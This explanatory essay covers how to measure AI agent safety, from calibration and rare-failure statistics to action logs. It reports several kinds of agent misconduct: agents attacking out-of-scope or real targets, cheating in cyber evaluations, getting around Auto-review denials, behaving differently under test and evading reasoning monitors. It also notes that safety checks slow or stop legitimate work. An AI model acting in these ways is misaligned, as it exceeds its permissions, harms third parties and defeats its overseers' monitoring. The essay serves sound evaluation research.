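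Kalai and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require stated probabilities. The researcher asks the same questions under several thresholds and checks whether the agent declines more often as the penalty rises. At a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right. They call this behavioural calibration. The test still divides responses only into right, wrong and "I don't know", and they acknowledge that errors differ in seriousness and that people express doubt in many other ways.

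Two models can have similar accuracy but very different rates of false statements. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6%, a difference of about three questions. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, where lower is better, Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. OpenAI designed and ran that benchmark, so the improvement needs independent confirmation, but it would hardly show in the GPQA Diamond scores.

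### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test may contain no examples of a failure that would be common in everyday use. If an agent fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 500 runs gives

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

A researcher who sees no failure in 500 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. For a large number of runs n, the limit is close to 3/n. An agent that runs 20,000 times a month could still fail up to about 120 times a month and be consistent with the test result. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

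Ten runs on each of 50 tasks provide less information than 500 different tasks, just as related exam items provide less information than unrelated ones. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Showing that a component reduces rare failures takes even more runs. Detecting that a critic halves a 6% failure rate takes about 750 runs of each configuration by the power formula used earlier, and detecting that it halves a 0.6% rate takes about 7,800. These numbers assume independent runs, since pairing doesn't help much when most failures occur at random.

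Rare failures matter more under deliberate attack because an attacker can try repeatedly. OpenAI's system card includes a test in which attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in n attempts. Another test covers prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file try to redirect an agent. The share of prompt injections that OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attacks were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%, but for 1,000 it would still be only 12%. Real attacks aren't independent, and an attacker can reuse one that works.

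### Failures that consist of actions

An exam score would not reflect the following failures in an agent that pays a company's invoices. The agent could exceed its permission by approving a payment above its limit, or misuse a file-search tool by opening salary records. It could deceive a user by claiming to have checked an invoice it never opened. It could also send a payment after an employee has told it to stop.

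Even a test of real tasks can miss such failures if it records only success. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to retrieve a final flag from simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that weren't. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools.

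Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. AISI's security team first noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. A score based only on whether the agent retrieved the flag would not have revealed the problem.

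Researchers can also measure a component's effect on actions by running the agent with and without it. OpenAI did this with Auto-review, which checks an agent's actions and can deny them. OpenAI reports that, on an internal test of unsafe computer use, Auto-review reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. It prevented about four fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's. As on exams, a component looks more useful when the baseline is weak. Astra's 0.6-point reduction could be due to chance, depending on the number of tasks.

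OpenAI also tested whether agents tried to get around a denial from Auto-review, which is similar to continuing after a stop instruction. Sol did so in 0.29% of cases and Astra in none. The number of trials matters for such small rates. With 500 trials, for example, zero cases would be compatible with a true rate of 0.6%, higher than Sol's.

### GPT-6 Astra on an exam and in a simulation

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The table compares them with two of OpenAI's own results.

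| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GPQA Diamond (OpenAI) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Runs that went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Simulated runs with a completed attack on out-of-scope targets (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI tested the model before its public release and had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. All the attacks took place in simulation. An older model, GPT-5.5, completed none. These percentages exclude failed attempts, so they reflect skill as well as willingness.

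Unclear permission may explain part of Astra's rate. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The other two models never asked. But unclear instructions can't explain all of Astra's rate, because it still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment.

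The two GPQA scores are nearly equal, so they did not reveal the difference that AISI found. The two tests of scope also give conflicting results about which model is safer. OpenAI built its test after the July incident in which its agents broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of overreach without learning to respect limits in other situations.

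*OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues for a similar explanation. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour but almost exactly the same number for minor misbehaviour. The critique takes this as a sign that OpenAI had suppressed particular failures without fixing their cause. The pattern could also result from training that deliberately focused on the most serious misbehaviour.

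The same critique cites a separate AISI result in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in up to 12% of simulated runs when the rules on internet access were ambiguous. The difference between 12% and 29.2% further suggests that the rate depends on the scenario, and neither figure estimates how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Both figures apply only to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra had followed it by December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

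### Whether models behave differently during a test

A multiple-choice question is easy to recognise as a test because it has lettered options and a known answer, and a mistake has no consequences. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognises a test will look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Agents can also find out who is testing them. In an experiment reported in April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The experiment tested only one agent, which had an environment to explore, and recognising a test doesn't necessarily change an agent's behaviour.

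To detect such changes, OpenAI examines the reasoning that models write before acting. Its system card defines "metagaming" as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" as acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. Examining written reasoning can miss cases because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, in which case a low score would not show that it lacks a skill.

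AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results. The 29.2% may be too high if the model attacks because it infers that its targets are simulated and the attack is harmless, or too low if it holds back because it infers that researchers are watching. A researcher can investigate this by comparing failure rates on the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

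Exam questions can misrepresent ordinary behaviour even if the model doesn't notice it is being tested. Gringras cites *IatroBench*, which presented the same clinical case as a patient's question and as a physician's consultation. All five models it could test gave less information to the patient. A medical exam written in professional language may therefore overstate how much help a patient would receive. Single questions also leave out the rest of a conversation. OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, for example, use conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

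### What knowledge tests can still do for safety

A defender of knowledge tests can reasonably reply that they were never meant to detect forbidden actions. The tests are inexpensive to run, and developers can still use them to screen out unsuitable agents or to check that a safety component hasn't damaged useful abilities.

Screening works well when knowledge is necessary for safety. If a medical agent scores near chance on questions about drug interactions, its developer has good reason not to let it advise patients, even without a longer test. A high score only justifies moving on to more expensive tests. Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat failed to prevent a model's misaligned behaviour on agent tasks. Correct exam answers are even weaker evidence of safe action than safe conversation is.

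A knowledge test also helps little in deciding which frontier models most need testing for dangerous behaviour. Sol and Astra, for example, have nearly equal GPQA Diamond scores.

There is a stronger case for using a knowledge test to check whether a safety measure reduces accuracy, because the test measures accuracy directly. Gringras also cites a study by Huang and colleagues (not the Huang who studied self-correction), which found that safety training could reduce reasoning accuracy by 7% to 31%. A safety test alone would have missed this loss. To claim that a component causes no such loss, a developer still needs an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance.

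This check can cover only situations in which the component acts. A safety component that reviews payments before the agent sends them does nothing while the agent answers chemistry questions, so it will not lower the agent's GPQA score. It may still block many legitimate payments. OpenAI acknowledges that the extra safety checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Measuring this disruption requires ordinary agent tasks on which the safety checks might intervene.

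### Matching the measurement to the failure

The table lists a suitable measurement for each failure and the results a developer would need to report. These results should cover the agent with and without the component.

| Failure | Measurement | Results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | Items with a stated penalty and the option to decline | Right, wrong and declined answers, and calibration |
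| Rare failure | Many independent runs | Failures, number of runs and upper limit on the rate |
| Unsafe help after persistence | Repeated conversations of several turns | Share of conversations that stay safe through all attempts |
| Carrying out a malicious request | AgentHarm | Refusals, completed harmful tasks and completed harmless tasks |
| Unsafe action during a task | Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions by type, and tasks completed |
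| Exceeding permission or misusing a tool | Tasks with explicit limits, with a review of the action log | Every action outside the limits, including those in successful runs |
| Deceiving a user | Comparison of the agent's messages with its action log | False claims about what it did |
| Continuing after a stop instruction | Tasks that a user interrupts at different points | Actions after the instruction, and how long the agent took to stop |

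Measuring some kinds of deception requires dedicated questions. AISI's RealityTest, for instance, measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It is based on how people ask this in practice and covers speech and text in five languages.

### AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench

AgentHarm tests whether an agent resists misuse. It gives the agent explicitly malicious tasks that require several steps and simulated tools, then checks whether the agent refuses and how much of the task it completes. According to Gringras, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in the original study that leading models were unexpectedly compliant.

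The main difficulty is that an incompetent agent can look safe. A critic that lowers the share of harmful tasks an agent completes may have made the agent more cautious or just worse at using tools. Researchers can check which by also running harmless tasks that require the same tools and number of steps. If the agent completes fewer of those too, the critic has probably reduced its general ability. The user in AgentHarm has bad intentions, so a good result there doesn't show that an agent will respect its limits when the user is honest. In AISI's July incident, nobody had asked the agents to target real organisations.

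Agent-SafetyBench covers a wider range of unsafe behaviour, including mistakes during tasks the user didn't intend to be harmful. An agent uses tools in simulated environments, and a language model judges the record of the agent's actions. Gringras reports that Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models on the benchmark's 2,000 cases and that none reached a safety score of 60%.

That result describes an earlier generation of models and can't be used to judge GPT-6 Astra. The cases are designed to expose problems, so the result doesn't estimate how often agents act unsafely in everyday use. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own difficult safety tests. A single percentage can also hide that one kind of failure has become less common while another has become more common, such as fewer leaks of private data but more deleted files. As with AgentHarm, a developer also needs to count how many harmless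 tasks the agent completes.

Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases, which is an advantage for comparing configurations. If a component changed the outcome on 14% of them, a paired test could reliably detect a difference of about 2.3 percentage points. But a developer who needs to rule out a failure that occurs in one run out of 10,000 would need far more cases.

Both benchmarks use simulated tools, which a model may recognise as simulated, and both are public, so their tasks can end up in training data. A model that has learned to refuse those particular requests might still comply with new ones. A private set of tasks based on the agent's actual tools and permissions would test a particular product better, although outsiders couldn't compare the results with those of other agents.

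The scaffold may matter more on such tasks than on multiple-choice safety questions, where Gringras found that it explained only 0.5% of the variation. He cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. In that study, the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to run an agent benchmark on the complete agent a company plans to release.

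### Reviewing the action log

An action log records each tool call, its exact inputs and its result. Reviewing it can reveal a forbidden action in a run that ended successfully. It can also help explain ordinary errors, such as those in Fu and colleagues' study, where correct answers appeared in the agents' messages but not in the final output.

AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff manually review transcripts before publishing capability results so that cheating doesn't inflate the scores. As far as AISI knows, no cheating has gone undetected in the results it reports, but its reviewers could have missed some.

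Reading every log is impractical for an agent that runs thousands of times, and a small random sample often misses rare failures. If 60 of 20,000 runs contain a forbidden payment, a reviewer who reads 200 randomly chosen logs has a 55% chance of missing all 60. A program can search all 20,000 logs for payments above the limit or actions after a stop instruction. A person or a language model has to read the logs to find failures that depend on context, such as misleading a user. AISI has released two open-source tools for this work, Transect and Inspect Scout.

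If a language model does the first reading, a person should check the runs it flags and a random sample of the rest, because the flagged runs alone can't show how many failures it missed. The reviewers shouldn't know which runs included the safety component, and they should judge mainly by the recorded actions, since an agent's own account may be wrong. OpenAI found that when researchers instructed Astra to evade monitors that read its written reasoning, it could sometimes do so. For the invoice agent, the bank's record of each payment is better evidence than the agent's explanation of why it paid.
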